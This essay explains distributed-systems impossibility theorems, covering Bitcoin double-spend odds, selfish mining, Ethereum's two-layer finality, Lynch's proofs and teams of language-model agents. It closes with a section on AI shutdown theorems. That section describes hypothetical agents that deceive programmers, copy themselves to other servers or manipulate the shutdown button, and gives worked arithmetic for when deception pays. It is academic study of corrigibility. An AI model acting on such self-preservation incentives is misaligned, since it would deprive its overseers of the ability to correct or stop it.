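Suppose an attacker with 10 per cent of the computing power buys goods from a merchant, who hands them over once five blocks have followed the one containing the payment. Meanwhile, the attacker builds a secret chain that branches off just before the payment and includes a transaction returning the same coin to the attacker. If the secret chain ever overtakes the public one, the attacker publishes it and every miner switches to it.

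Let *q* be the probability that the attacker finds the next block and *p* the probability that an honest miner does, here 0.1 and 0.9. If the attacker is *d* blocks behind, the probability of ever catching up is (*q*/*p*)ᵈ, or (1/9)ᵈ with these values. The same formula gives the probability that a gambler playing at bad odds ever wins back a loss.

The merchant doesn't know how many blocks the attacker has already found. Nakamoto assumes that the honest miners took the average time to find their *z* blocks, so the attacker's total follows a Poisson distribution with mean *zq*/*p*. For five blocks the mean is 5/9, or about 0.56. Multiplying the probability of each total by the probability of catching up from there gives:

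| Blocks the attacker has found | Probability | Chance of catching up | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.38% | 1 in 59,049 | 0.0010% |
| 1 | 31.88% | 1 in 6,561 | 0.0049% |
| 2 | 8.85% | 1 in 729 | 0.0121% |
| 3 | 1.64% | 1 in 81 | 0.0202% |
| 4 | 0.23% | 1 in 9 | 0.0253% |
| 5 or more | 0.03% | certain | 0.0278% |

The products add up to about 0.091 per cent, which matches the 0.0009137 in Nakamoto's table. The same calculation for six blocks gives 0.024 per cent, which also matches the table.

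The arithmetic is right, but the assumption about time makes the result too low. When honest miners are slow, the attacker has more time to work, and this raises the attacker's chances more than a quick run of honest blocks lowers them. *Double spend races* (2017) corrects the analysis with an exact formula. For an attacker with 10 per cent of the mining power, the true probabilities of success are about 0.18 per cent after five blocks and 0.059 per cent after six, roughly double Nakamoto's figures. A merchant who wants the risk below 0.1 per cent therefore needs to wait for six blocks, rather than the five in Nakamoto's table.

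Bitcoin's main software shows a payment as confirmed when its block is six deep, a convention that *Estimation of Miner Hash Rates and Consensus on Blockchains* (2017) traces to Nakamoto's formula. The six include the block with the payment, whereas Nakamoto's text counts only the blocks after it. By Nakamoto's figures, a merchant needs to wait for 24 blocks if an attacker has 30 per cent of the computing power, and for 340 blocks, or more than two days, if the attacker has 45 per cent. An attacker with more than half always succeeds eventually. *Analysis of Hashrate-Based Double Spending* (2014) adds that no number of confirmations reduces the risk to zero, even when the attacker is weak.

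### What Nakamoto changed

Unlike the classical model, Bitcoin's uses computing power in place of identity, so the fault bound is a share of the world's mining hardware rather than a number of machines. Agreement is also probabilistic. Chance affects safety as well as speed, unlike in Ben-Or's protocol, because a lucky attacker can break agreement.

Lastly, no decision in Bitcoin is ever final, because a longer chain may always turn up. In Paxos, by contrast, a decision becomes permanent at a specific moment. A Bitcoin miner also can't prove to a newcomer that a payment is settled, whereas in PBFT, signed votes from a quorum are enough proof on their own. *How Does Blockchain Security Dictate Blockchain Implementation?* (2021) calls such a proof a certificate and shows that protocols can't produce one unless the total amount of the resource that participants hold is known. Bitcoin miners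 don't know how much computing power exists, so they can't rule out a longer, unpublished chain.

### Bitcoin and the one-third bound

Bitcoin's new achievement was open membership. It survives attackers with almost half the computing power, and people often say this beats the one-third bound on Byzantine faults, but that bound applies when messages are unsigned or the network is only partially synchronous. With signatures and known delays, classical protocols can already survive any minority of faulty processes with certainty. Bitcoin also needs known delays. Under partial synchrony, it can't guarantee agreement even if everyone is honest.

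The claim is right in the narrow sense that Bitcoin's miners can reach agreement without signing their messages, because proof of work does part of what signatures do. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden explain why this doesn't contradict the old theorem. In the proof with the ring of six, a faulty process has to simulate copies of the honest ones. The classical model doesn't limit how much a process can compute, but a process that must solve puzzles for each copy soon runs out of computing power.

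### Proofs after deployment

Bitcoin had been running for about six years when Garay, Kiayias and Leonardos (2015), in *The Bitcoin Backbone Protocol*, proved two properties of its core protocol. *Common prefix* means that honest miners' chains are the same once each miner ignores its last few blocks, except with a probability that shrinks as more blocks are ignored. *Chain quality* means that honest miners contribute at least a certain share of the blocks. Together these ensure that payments eventually enter the record and stay there, provided that the attacker has less than half the computing power and the network is fast compared with the rate at which miners find blocks. As the network gets slower, Bitcoin can tolerate an attacker with only a smaller share of the computing power. The original proof also assumed a fixed number of participants.

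*Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol in Asynchronous Networks* (Pass, Seeman and shelat, 2017) analyzes Nakamoto consensus in a model where participants can come and go and an adversary can delay messages. The proof needs an upper limit on the delay, despite the word "asynchronous" in the title, and the paper describes an attack that works without one. The proof-of-work puzzle also has to be hard enough that blocks appear slowly compared with the longest delay.

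Suppose an attacker has 40 per cent of the computing power in a network that finds a block every ten minutes on average. The attacker then finds a block every 25 minutes, and the honest miners find one every 16.7 minutes. After one honest miner finds a block, the others may waste their work until they receive it. If the block takes ten seconds to reach them, the honest chain still grows by a block every 16.8 minutes. But if it takes ten minutes, the honest chain may grow by only one block every 26.7 minutes, and the attacker, who doesn't have to wait for messages, overtakes it.

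These proofs assume that most of the computing power belongs to miners who follow the rules. Nakamoto had argued that even a greedy miner would find it more profitable to follow them. Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, showed that this is wrong. In their strategy, *selfish mining*, a group of miners that finds a block keeps it secret and starts on the next one, while the other miners keep building on the last public block. If the group finds a second block first, it can wait until the others find one and then publish both of its own, which causes the others' block to be discarded. If the others find a block while the group is only one ahead, the group publishes its block at once and tries to win the tie.

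The group loses some blocks in this way, but the others can lose a larger share of theirs. Suppose a group has a quarter of the computing power and wins every tie. Out of every four blocks found, one is the group's, and that block can displace one of the three honest ones. The group then has one of the three remaining blocks, so it earns a third of the rewards with a quarter of the power.

Eyal and Sirer concluded that a group of any size could profit from selfish mining, and that miners who care only about money would join until the group had a majority. They proposed that miners choose at random between tied branches, which would protect Bitcoin against groups with less than a quarter of the mining power. So the threshold of one half holds if miners follow the protocol regardless of profit, but it is lower if they need a financial reason to follow it.

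### Impossibility with open membership

Many newer blockchains use *proof of stake*, in which influence depends on how many coins a participant has locked up as a deposit. Such a system does have a list, because the chain records the deposits, but the list changes and some of the people on it may be offline. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden therefore arrange protocols by how much the participants can know about who is taking part. The last two columns give the largest share of faulty participants, weighted by resources, that a suitable protocol can survive:

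| Setting | Who takes part | Example | Known delays | Partial synchrony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully permissionless | Unknown | Bitcoin | Under 1/2 | None |
| Dynamically available | Some of those on a changing list | Ouroboros | Under 1/2 | None |
| Quasi-permissionless | All of those on a changing list | Algorand | Under 1/2 | Under 1/3 |
| Permissioned | All of those on a fixed list | Tendermint | Under 1/2 | Under 1/3 |

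In the fully permissionless setting, every deterministic agreement protocol has a run in which the honest participants never finish, as in FLP, even though message delays have a known bound. This holds even if the faulty participants have a tiny share of the resources and only crash or send their messages late. Agreement with *f* faults takes *f* + 1 rounds, so if a new faulty participant can appear in every round, no fixed number of rounds is enough. To rule out protocols that have no fixed limit but always finish eventually, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden use a bivalence argument like the one for FLP. The result doesn't apply to Bitcoin because its agreement is only probabilistic.

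Randomness doesn't help with the "None" entries in the table. Suppose the participants form two halves, East and West, everyone is honest, and anybody may be offline. Consider three runs:

- Only East is online, and its members all start with 0. They must decide 0 without waiting for West, which may never return.
- Only West is online, and its members all start with 1. They must decide 1.
- Both are online with these inputs, but the network delays all messages between them. East receives exactly what it received when West was offline and decides 0, while West decides 1.

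If the protocol may fail with probability ε, the two halves still disagree in the third run with probability at least 1 − 2ε. That probability can't exceed ε, so ε must be at least one-third, however much computing power or cryptography the protocol uses.

The proof closely resembles the one for CAP, but the designer now has to choose how the protocol handles absent participants. *Resource Pools and the CAP Theorem* (2020) distinguishes protocols that are *adaptive*, like Bitcoin, from protocols that offer *finality*, like Algorand. If half the participants disappear, Bitcoin's miners carry on, but in a partition they build two histories and later discard one. Participants in a protocol like PBFT never finalize conflicting histories, but they stop if too many of them go offline.

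Tolerating absences has other drawbacks, even when the maximum message delay is known. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that a protocol that tolerates them can't confirm payments at the network's actual speed when everything goes well. If messages may take ten seconds but normally take a tenth of a second, participants must still allow for the full ten seconds, because silence might mean that others are offline or that their messages are late. A protocol with a reliable list of active participants can confirm in a few tenths of a second. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) shows that punishment doesn't work well in the dynamically available setting either, because an attacker strong enough to create conflicting histories can also avoid losing more than honest participants do.

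### Ethereum's two layers

*Ebb-and-Flow Protocols* (Neu, Tas and Tse, 2020) proposed keeping two records and letting each user choose between them. Participants run an adaptive protocol that produces an *available* record. They periodically feed snapshots of it into a second protocol, similar to PBFT, that produces a *finalized* record. The available record always begins with the finalized one. The finalized record falls behind during a partition or when many participants are offline, and catches up afterwards. A café can rely on the available record, while somebody selling a house can wait for the finalized one.

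This doesn't contradict the theorem, because neither record has both guarantees. With known delays, the available record is safe and keeps growing as long as fewer than half of the online participants are Byzantine. The finalized record may stall, but it is safe whatever the delays if fewer than a third of all participants are Byzantine.

Ethereum, a blockchain that processes payments and runs programs, has a similar structure. It moved from proof of work to proof of stake, and its current protocol, Gasper, combines two mechanisms. Every 12 seconds, one validator proposes a block and about 1/32 of all validators vote on which block is the head of the chain. One mechanism, LMD GHOST, picks the branch with the most support in validators' latest votes, so the chain continues to grow when many validators are offline. The other, Casper FFG, finalizes blocks after two rounds of voting in which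 validators with at least two-thirds of the stake agree.

Each round takes 32 blocks, or 6.4 minutes. Ben Edgington, who coordinates work on faster finality at the Ethereum Foundation, wrote in 2026 that a payment takes 16 minutes on average to become final, and that between 63 and 95 of the latest blocks are normally unfinalized. If validators finalized two conflicting histories, each history would have votes from validators holding two-thirds of the stake, so validators holding at least a third must have voted for both. Ethereum would destroy their deposits, which Edgington put at almost 13 million ether.

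Both mechanisms mattered in May 2023, when bugs struck two programs that together ran more than half of Ethereum's validators. Finality stalled, but over 90 per cent of the scheduled blocks still appeared and payments continued, according to Zanolini (2026), in *Why Ethereum Needs a Dynamically Available Protocol*. When Solana failed in February 2024, it produced no blocks for five hours, and users of its lending and trading programs couldn't adjust their positions.

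If validators stay offline, Ethereum gradually reduces their deposits through an *inactivity leak*. Suppose 40 per cent of the stake goes offline. The remaining 60 per cent is less than the two-thirds needed for finality, but once the leak has reduced the missing 40 to 30, the active 60 make up two-thirds of the remaining 90 and finality resumes. If a network partition had cut off the missing validators, however, they would be running their own chain, where the leak would reduce the other side's deposits. If the partition lasted long enough, each side would finalize its own history, even though no validator had broken a rule. Ethereum's finality therefore depends on partitions ending before that point.

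Gasper's two mechanisms also interfere with each other. Neu and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled message delays could withhold votes and time their release to keep honest validators split between two branches, so that neither branch got two-thirds of the vote. With many validators, an attacker with any fixed share of the stake could eventually do this. Zanolini writes that later patches to LMD GHOST have not fixed the problem, although Gasper works well in practice.

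Ethereum's researchers plan to separate the two layers completely. Zanolini cites the impossibility result as the reason for having two layers. In the planned design, a random committee of about 256 validators votes on each block, and all validators vote on finality separately, at their own pace. Edgington thought the separation might arrive in 2027, but the researchers did not yet have a complete design. Gasper remains in use for now. The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, was still on test networks in late November 2026, with no date for the main network, as EconoTimes reported in *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

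A revised roadmap published in July also includes finality after one round of voting, according to the research firm Four Pillars. This would nearly halve the wait for finality, but it would reduce the share of hostile stake that Ethereum can tolerate from a third to about a fifth or a sixth, much as Alpenglow does for Solana. *Upgrading Finality 2* (Edgington, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people and organizations that use or maintain Ethereum, few of whom supported this trade-off. Some worried that a large exchange, or a bug in one program, could affect 17 to 20 per cent of the stake. Several were more willing to let finality pause more often, as long as the available chain kept going.

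## How impossibility proofs guided design, and how much

Theorems seem to have guided some designs but come too late to guide others. Ethereum's researchers cite an impossibility theorem as their reason for separating two layers, while Bitcoin ran for about six years before anyone proved what its protocol could guarantee. Knowing how theorists find these theorems, and what else the work produces, helps in judging how much the theorems contributed.

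### Lynch's account of the work

Lynch planned to prepare for her 1989 survey by reading every impossibility proof in distributed computing in a couple of weeks, but there were far too many. The hundred or so results used about ten techniques, all of which rely on the limits of local knowledge.

Her earliest example dates from 1976. Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard studied two processes, A and B, that take turns using a resource, such as a printer. They communicate through one shared variable, which a process can read and change in a single step. Two values, "free" and "busy", are enough to keep both from printing at once, but also guaranteeing that neither waits forever takes three. With only two, the variable must hold the same value in situations that call for different behavior. For instance, B may be printing in one situation and not need the printer in the other. If A is in the same state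 in both, it can't tell them apart. A has to start printing when B doesn't need the printer, so it also starts when B is printing.

Dijkstra and others had published algorithms for this problem, but each paper solved a slightly different version. Cremers and Hibbard needed one exact version. They had to specify when a process must keep taking steps, since no protocol can make progress if processes may stop halfway through it. They also had to let the processes decide when to request the printer, because otherwise a protocol could meet the definition by never letting them ask. And they could require progress only if users eventually returned the printer. Lynch doubts that a field with algorithms but no impossibility proofs would develop such precise problem statements.

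Exact statements also expose assumptions that experienced people overlook. Lynch and two colleagues proved that a protocol can't deliver messages reliably over an unreliable channel using a fixed set of packet labels. Network engineers considered this almost folk wisdom. But the proof had to assume a limit on the number of packets sent per message when all goes well. While Lynch was trying to prove that no protocol could work without that limit, other researchers found one that does, by sending more and more packets for each new message.

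### A failed proof that produced an algorithm

Lynch's group extended the printer problem to *n* processes and two kinds of fairness. *Bounded waiting* limits how often others may overtake a waiting process. The weaker condition, *no lockout*, guarantees only that every process eventually gets its turn.

Bounded waiting requires at least *n* + 1 values. The proof has the processes request the printer one at a time, each pausing after it has changed the variable. With too few values, two processes, say the third and the seventh, leave the variable with the same value. The first three then can't detect the later requests, so they can keep using the printer in turn and overtake the seventh more often than the limit allows.

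The group expected that guaranteeing no lockout would also take about *n* values, because it seemed unlikely that *n* processes could share fairly if the variable had too few values for each to record its presence. But the proof for bounded waiting doesn't carry over, because showing that the seventh process waits forever requires letting it keep taking steps, and its next step may alert the others. Every other attempt at a proof also failed. By studying why, the group worked out what features a fair algorithm would need and found one that uses only about *n*/2 values. For 100 processes, that is about 50 values, compared with at least 101 for bounded waiting.

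The algorithm was too complicated to be useful. Lynch calls it a "counterexample algorithm" because its purpose is to refute a conjecture. She advises theorists to alternate between looking for a proof and looking for an algorithm, since her own guesses about which would succeed were wrong about half the time. The bound of *f* + 1 rounds for synchronous agreement, by contrast, came from algorithms that failed.

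Lynch thinks the most obvious use of an impossibility result is to show people when to stop looking for a solution. She concedes that most system builders keep trying, because their goals are flexible and they may settle for a method that works with high enough probability. Because of the theorem, they then have to state more clearly what their system does. One designer's reaction to FLP was "of course". Another team learned that their system could not provide a guarantee they believed it had, so they corrected the claim and continued the project. Lynch adds that impossibility results have prompted new randomized algorithms, and that the models behind the proofs are useful for specifying and checking software.

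### Mapping what is possible

A theorem and an algorithm are more informative together. If the algorithm does as well as the theorem permits, designers know where the boundary lies and can compare what different assumptions would gain them. Lynch's survey contains enough results to draw such a map for one task, in which *n* processes in a ring choose a leader:

| What the designer can assume | What is possible |
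|---|---|
| Identical, deterministic processes | No protocol works |
| Identical processes that toss coins and know *n* | A leader emerges with probability 1 |
| Distinct identity numbers, asynchronous network | About *n* log *n* messages, and no fewer |
| Distinct identity numbers, synchronous network, plenty of time | About *n* messages |

Identical processes running in lockstep fail to elect a leader because they all take the same steps, so if one declares itself leader, they all do. In the last row, a process can learn something from a round in which no message arrives, but the running time grows exponentially with the identity numbers.

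The field's fullest account of which problems can be solved grew out of *k-set agreement*, in which the processes may decide on up to *k* different inputs. Consensus is the case *k* = 1. Soma Chaudhuri posed the problem in 1990 and gave a simple asynchronous algorithm. With five processes and two possible crashes, each process waits for three inputs, counting its own, and decides the smallest. If the inputs are 1 to 5, the smallest of any three is 1, 2 or 3, so there are at most three different decisions. In general, the algorithm works if *k* is greater than the number of possible crashes. Chaudhuri conjectured that no algorithm could do better, and three teams independently proved it in 1993.

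The reason is easiest to see in a picture. Start with consensus between two processes, A with input 0 and B with input 1. Each writes its input to a register and then reads the other's. Draw a dot for everything a process might have seen, and join two dots if they can occur in the same run:

A saw only A – B saw both – A saw both – B saw only B

The first dot must decide 0, because A may be running alone, and the last must decide 1. Somewhere along the line, a dot that decides 0 is next to one that decides 1, and that pair represents a run in which A and B disagree. Another round of writing and reading cuts each link into three, but the two ends still decide 0 and 1, so A and B still disagree in some run.

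Now there is a third process, C, with input 2, and the processes may make up to two different decisions. Each run joins three dots, so the picture is a triangle divided into smaller triangles (13 after one round, if processes act one at a time or in simultaneous groups). Each corner of the large triangle is a process that saw only itself and must decide its own input. Along the side between A's corner and B's, no process has seen C's input, so every decision is 0 or 1. The other two sides follow the same rule. A lemma that Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 implies that at least one small triangle has all three values at its corners. In that run the processes make three different decisions, but only two are allowed.

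Maurice Herlihy and Nir Shavit generalized this kind of picture into a theorem. They represented all possible inputs of a task as a shape made of points, lines, triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. Processes that share registers can solve the task wait-free exactly when it is possible to cut this shape into small enough pieces and give every corner an output so that each piece gets a combination the task allows. Three processes cannot solve two-set agreement this way because the shape of allowed outputs has a hole where the triangle 0, 1, 2 would be. The sides of the input triangle go around this hole, and the solid triangle cannot stretch across it without tearing. Consensus cannot be solved this way because its allowed outputs form disconnected parts.

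Lynch describes such topological proofs as extensions of her chain arguments to more dimensions. In 1989 she wondered whether six theorems might imply all the rest. Herlihy and Shavit came close to that for one large class of tasks, because their condition holds for exactly the tasks in that class that can be solved. But the condition can be hard to apply. Eli Gafni and Elias Koutsoupias proved in 1999 that no algorithm can determine for every task whether a wait-free solution exists, even with only three processes.

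In a synchronous system, *k*-set agreement lets designers trade precision for speed. Up to six crashes can force consensus to take seven rounds, but four rounds are enough if two different decisions are acceptable, and three rounds are enough if three different decisions are. This is little help with replication, because the replicas of a bank account must agree on a single next request. Detailed theory can therefore describe options that few builders need.

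The number of impossibility results kept growing. Faith Fich and Eric Ruppert called their 2003 survey *Hundreds of Impossibility Results for Distributed Computing*, and *Impossibility Results for Distributed Computing* (Attiya and Ellen, 2014) is 162 pages long. But engineers regularly mention only a handful, such as FLP, CAP and the Byzantine bound.

### How much credit the theorems deserve

The best-documented influence is on other theory. Lynch writes that FLP was "worrisome" because practical systems need consensus, and that she and her colleagues developed partial synchrony to get around it. According to the 2007 prize citation for that work, every fault-tolerant system of the previous two decades, including Petal and the Google file system, rested on the separation of safety from progress. But Petal's engineers used Paxos, which Lamport found, by his own account, while trying to refute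 a claim about the Echo file system. The citation shows that these systems have the structure Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer described, but not that their designers got it from the paper.

Builders' own statements are better evidence, such as Burrows's explanation that Chubby needs clocks because of FLP. Ken Birman led the development of the Isis toolkit, which French air traffic control, the US Navy's Aegis system and the New York Stock Exchange all used. His slides list Isis and Paxos under "Real systems informed by sound theory", but sound theory includes models and correctness proofs as well as impossibility theorems, and the slides don't separate their effects.

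Other designs came before the theory or had other motives. IBM sold processors with compare-and-swap 18 years before Herlihy's paper, and MIPS chose its instructions to satisfy customers. Viewstamped Replication is harder to classify. Oki and Liskov justified it by a practical problem with backups and worked independently of Paxos, but probably not of FLP. Lynch spent 1981–82 in Liskov's group at MIT, proved FLP with her co-authors at the end of that visit, and stayed in the group until about 1990. In 1986, while Viewstamped Replication was in development, Oki and two colleagues published their own impossibility proofs about databases on partitioned networks.

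Neither kind of evidence fully establishes a theorem's influence on a design. Builders might have produced the same design without the theorem they cite, or may have learned of a theorem they don't cite from a textbook or a colleague. Chandra's team at Google didn't mention FLP, although Chandra had spent years on ways around it. If an invention predates a theorem, the theorem can't have caused it, but may be a reason later designers kept it.

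Even well-informed retellings can reverse the order of events. As Lynch remembers it, the idea of approximate agreement came before FLP, out of work on synchronizing clocks. Brooker, in *The Essential Nancy Lynch*, presents it as a response to FLP, from people who asked how close they could get if exact agreement was impossible. His account fits the publication dates, 1985 for FLP and 1986 for approximate agreement.

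Lynch thinks the most obvious benefit of impossibility proofs is that they stop people from attempting the impossible. This benefit is also the hardest to document, because people rarely publish a decision not to try something. The surviving evidence suggests that the theorems deserve substantial credit for clearer claims and for the models in which later designers proved their protocols correct. They seem to deserve less credit for any particular protocol, and very little for the first appearance of compare-and-swap.

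### Teams of language models

A recent dispute tests how such theorems apply to a new kind of system. *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, a 2026 blog post by a software verification researcher, argues that FLP limits teams of language-model agents that write programs together. It replies to people who expect the next generation of models to have no coordination problems.

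The post argues that a user's request, such as "an app to track recipes", describes many possible programs. Each agent writes one part, so the agents have to agree on which program they are building. An agent reads its messages only when it has finished reasoning or its tools have finished running, so there is no limit on how long a message can wait. An agent can also crash, for instance by starting a command that never ends. The post concludes that no team of agents, however intelligent, can guarantee both that its software is correct and that its members will reach agreement.

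The post is right that intelligence makes no difference to FLP, since the proof lets each process do unlimited computation in a single step. But the proof also assumes deterministic processes, and language models normally pick each word at random from a range of likely ones. FLP therefore doesn't apply to teams of such agents, or to Ben-Or's protocol, which is also randomized. But the agents' randomness doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Ben-Or's processes toss independent coins, and only at points where either result is safe. Copies of one model may all misread a request in the same way, and a random change to a program can undo a decision that other agents have relied on.

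Designers can change the other assumptions too. The software that runs the agents can set a deadline and shut down any agent that misses it, much as Isis made suspected processes crash. The post suggests letting agents check which others are still running, as a kind of failure detector, although an agent may be running and still be stuck. A team can also let one supervisor choose between conflicting proposals. The post objects that this will waste some agents' work, which is a real drawback but not something FLP rules out.

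The post also treats an agent that misunderstands the request as Byzantine, and concludes that consensus is impossible if more than (*n* − 1)/3 agents misunderstand. This conclusion is too strong, because the one-third bound concerns guarantees against the worst possible behavior, and an agent that makes an honest mistake may tell all the other agents the same thing. If every agent makes the same mistake, they may all agree on the wrong program. The distinction between fault types still leads to useful advice. Tests can catch a misreading and stop the agent, which turns a Byzantine fault into something more like a crash.

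Experiments suggest that the theorems don't explain why current teams of AI agents fail. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents had to agree on a number about which they had no preference. The network was synchronous, so FLP did not apply, yet larger groups agreed more slowly and less often, even when every agent was cooperative. A single Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that language-model agents can fail to agree even when well under a third of them are faulty, a level at which classical algorithms are guaranteed to work.

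The agents in *Can AI Agents Agree?* ran on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, small models by 2026 standards. The larger model reached agreement more often, so better models may remove some of these failures, as the post's opponents expect. A team could also have an ordinary program count the votes and record the decision instead of relying on the models to do it.

In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 8*, Meiklejohn (2026) recommends adapting proven methods from distributed systems, such as data structures whose copies can always be merged, while accepting that agents differ from ordinary processes. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) points out two differences: agents communicate in ambiguous natural language, and their failures can be errors of meaning, whereas classical models assume well-defined faults.

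### Four conditions for a useful theorem

The cases in which an impossibility theorem helped designers share four features. Other cases show what happens when one is missing.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Designers could change an assumption | FLP: they could add time-outs or coin tosses | CAP: they can't choose whether a cable breaks |
| Usable algorithms reached the bound | Paxos survives *f* crashes with 2*f* + 1 machines | The protocol with a fixed set of labels sends ever more packets |
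| Builders could check the new assumption | Raft's users can measure message delays and compare them with the time-out | Nobody can count hidden attackers or undiscovered shared bugs |
| A false assumption did limited harm | Paxos stalls and resumes later | Rampart could remove honest replicas that were only slow, leaving attackers with too large a share |

A theorem can be useful without meeting all four conditions. CAP still led designers to decide what each operation should do during a partition, and PBFT is valuable even though its users can't verify the number of faulty replicas. When fewer conditions hold, designers have to rely more on weaker goals or on trust. The list comes from a small number of well-known cases, most of them successes, so it is a hypothesis about what made the theorems useful.

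Teams of language models meet the first condition, since their designers control the deadlines and the supervisor. They meet the second only if conventional software runs the agreement protocol, because the models don't run it reliably.

The third is harder. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) measured how long different models took on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The fastest took 5.8 seconds and the slowest 370.6. A one-minute deadline would have cut off the slowest model, and a deadline long enough for that model would leave the fastest idle for about six minutes. The agents also often revised their answers after reading one another's reasoning, so a majority at one moment might not last.

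Whether the fourth condition holds depends on what the agents are allowed to do. A developer can restore the previous version of a program if two agents merge incompatible changes into it, but once the agents have sent a customer two contradictory e-mails, nobody can take them back.

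## What the theorems on AI shutdown prove

Software that runs a team of AI agents can stop any agent that misses a deadline, if the agent can't interfere. A more capable agent might interfere, for instance by copying itself to another server or talking its operators out of shutting it down. Whether it shuts down then depends partly on its own goals. Decision theorists study such agents by describing the preferences their choices reveal, whatever goes on inside them. The simplest model is an agent that maximizes *expected utility*. Such an agent gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility.

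### Five requirements

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. It must also not deceive or manipulate them, must repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and must preserve the programmers' control when it builds new agents. As a first step, they study the *shutdown problem*. The agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Its utility function should meet five requirements:

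1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make them press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 10 to continuing to run and 4 to shutting down, and the programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5. The agent's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If it can cut the probability to 0.1 by deceiving the programmers, its expected utility rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. It would therefore accept a loss of up to 2.4 in utility to deceive them.

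A bonus of 6 for shutting down removes the motive for deception, because both outcomes are then worth 10 and the probability of a press no longer matters. But with a bonus of 5.9, the same deception gains the agent 0.04, and with a bonus of 6.1, the agent gains 0.04 by raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.9. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent will give up some utility to prevent a press if the payoff for shutdown is too low, and to cause one if it is too high. Setting the payoff too high may be more dangerous, because an agent that can't reach the button might deliberately do harm so that the programmers press it.

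The bonus must be more accurate for agents that can manipulate the button more easily. If shifting the probability by 0.4 uses up 1 unit of the agent's utility, the agent leaves the button alone as long as shutdown is worth between 7.5 and 12.5. If the same shift uses up only 0.1, the range shrinks to between 9.75 and 10.25.

### Utility indifference

A fixed bonus also goes wrong when the agent's prospects change. If the agent wins a lottery and running on becomes worth 1,000, a bonus of 6 is far too small. The remedy is *utility indifference*, which recalculates the bonus for each course of action:

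*bonus* = (expected normal utility if nobody presses the button) − (expected shutdown utility if somebody does)

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) gave an early version. Armstrong imagined an AI with explosives beside it and a random event, ideally a quantum measurement, that would almost certainly set them off. A correcting term makes the AI value both results of the event equally. Armstrong proved that the AI then makes the same decisions before the event whatever the probability of each result, so it gains nothing by seizing the detonator. He warned that an AI able to rewrite itself might keep the correcting term but change its goals in other ways that defeat the term's purpose.

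In the three-step model of Soares and colleagues, the agent shuts down when the programmers press the button, and it won't give up any normal utility just to change the probability of a press. But the method fails in two ways.

The first concerns the agents and machines it builds. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery. Software that obeys shutdown commands gives a normal utility of 9.99 and a shutdown utility of 4. Software that ignores them is slightly easier to write and gives a normal utility of 10, but a shutdown utility of −1,000, because the machines keep going after the agent has stopped. The bonus raises the value of shutdown to 9.99 with the obedient software and to 10 with the software that ignores commands, so the agent writes the latter.

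The second failure arises because the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss gives it a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so its expected normal utility without a press is 10. The bonus gives it the same 10 when the arm presses the button. The agent therefore builds the arm, which breaks the third requirement. If an existing arm pressed the button after heads, the agent would remove it, which would break the second requirement.

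Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the second failure, but that the first was harder to fix because compensating the agent for shutdown is central to the method. The fourth and fifth requirements are also in tension, since it is unclear how much normal utility an agent should give up to keep its machines obedient. Shutdown itself is hard to define, because an agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people by stopping all its machinery at once.

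"Corrigibility" (2015) concluded that no solution yet existed, and that perhaps no simple combination of a normal and a shutdown utility function would work. Its theorems show that particular utility functions fail, which leaves open whether others could succeed. These results resemble the observation, before FLP, that every known commit protocol had a window of vulnerability.

### Thornley's assumptions

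*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves theorems about a wider class of agents, including some that don't maximize expected utility. Thornley's version of the problem is to design agents that shut down when someone presses the button, don't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

A *trajectory* is the whole course of an agent's actions and their results, up to shutdown. A *lottery* assigns probabilities to trajectories, according to the agent's own beliefs. The agent has preferences between lotteries, and never chooses an action if it prefers another that is available. Beyond this, the three theorems use the following assumptions:

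| Assumption | What it requires | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else it could choose | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | 1, 2, 3 |
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent | 2, 3 |
| Backward induction | The agent predicts what would follow each action at the next step, and judges the action by that | 1 |
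| Better chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X in place of Y | 1 |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | If two trajectories differ only in whether the agent tried to influence the button, it is indifferent between them | 1 |
| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to the agent | 1 |
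| Pareto indifference | Two trajectories are equally good if they bring the same utility at every step and any press comes at the same time | 3 |
| Patience | The agent will accept some loss at an earlier step for a large enough gain at a later one | 3 |

### Preferences lead to manipulation

The first theorem concerns a moment when the agent has three options: Prevent, Leave and Cause. The probability of a press is *p* if it chooses Prevent, *q* if it leaves the button alone and *r* if it chooses Cause, where *p* < *q* < *r*. The choice affects nothing else. Let U be the lottery that the agent expects if the button stays unpressed and P the lottery that it expects after a press, and let ≻ mean "is preferred to". The theorem is:

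*If U ≻ P, the agent always chooses Prevent. If P ≻ U, it always chooses Cause.*

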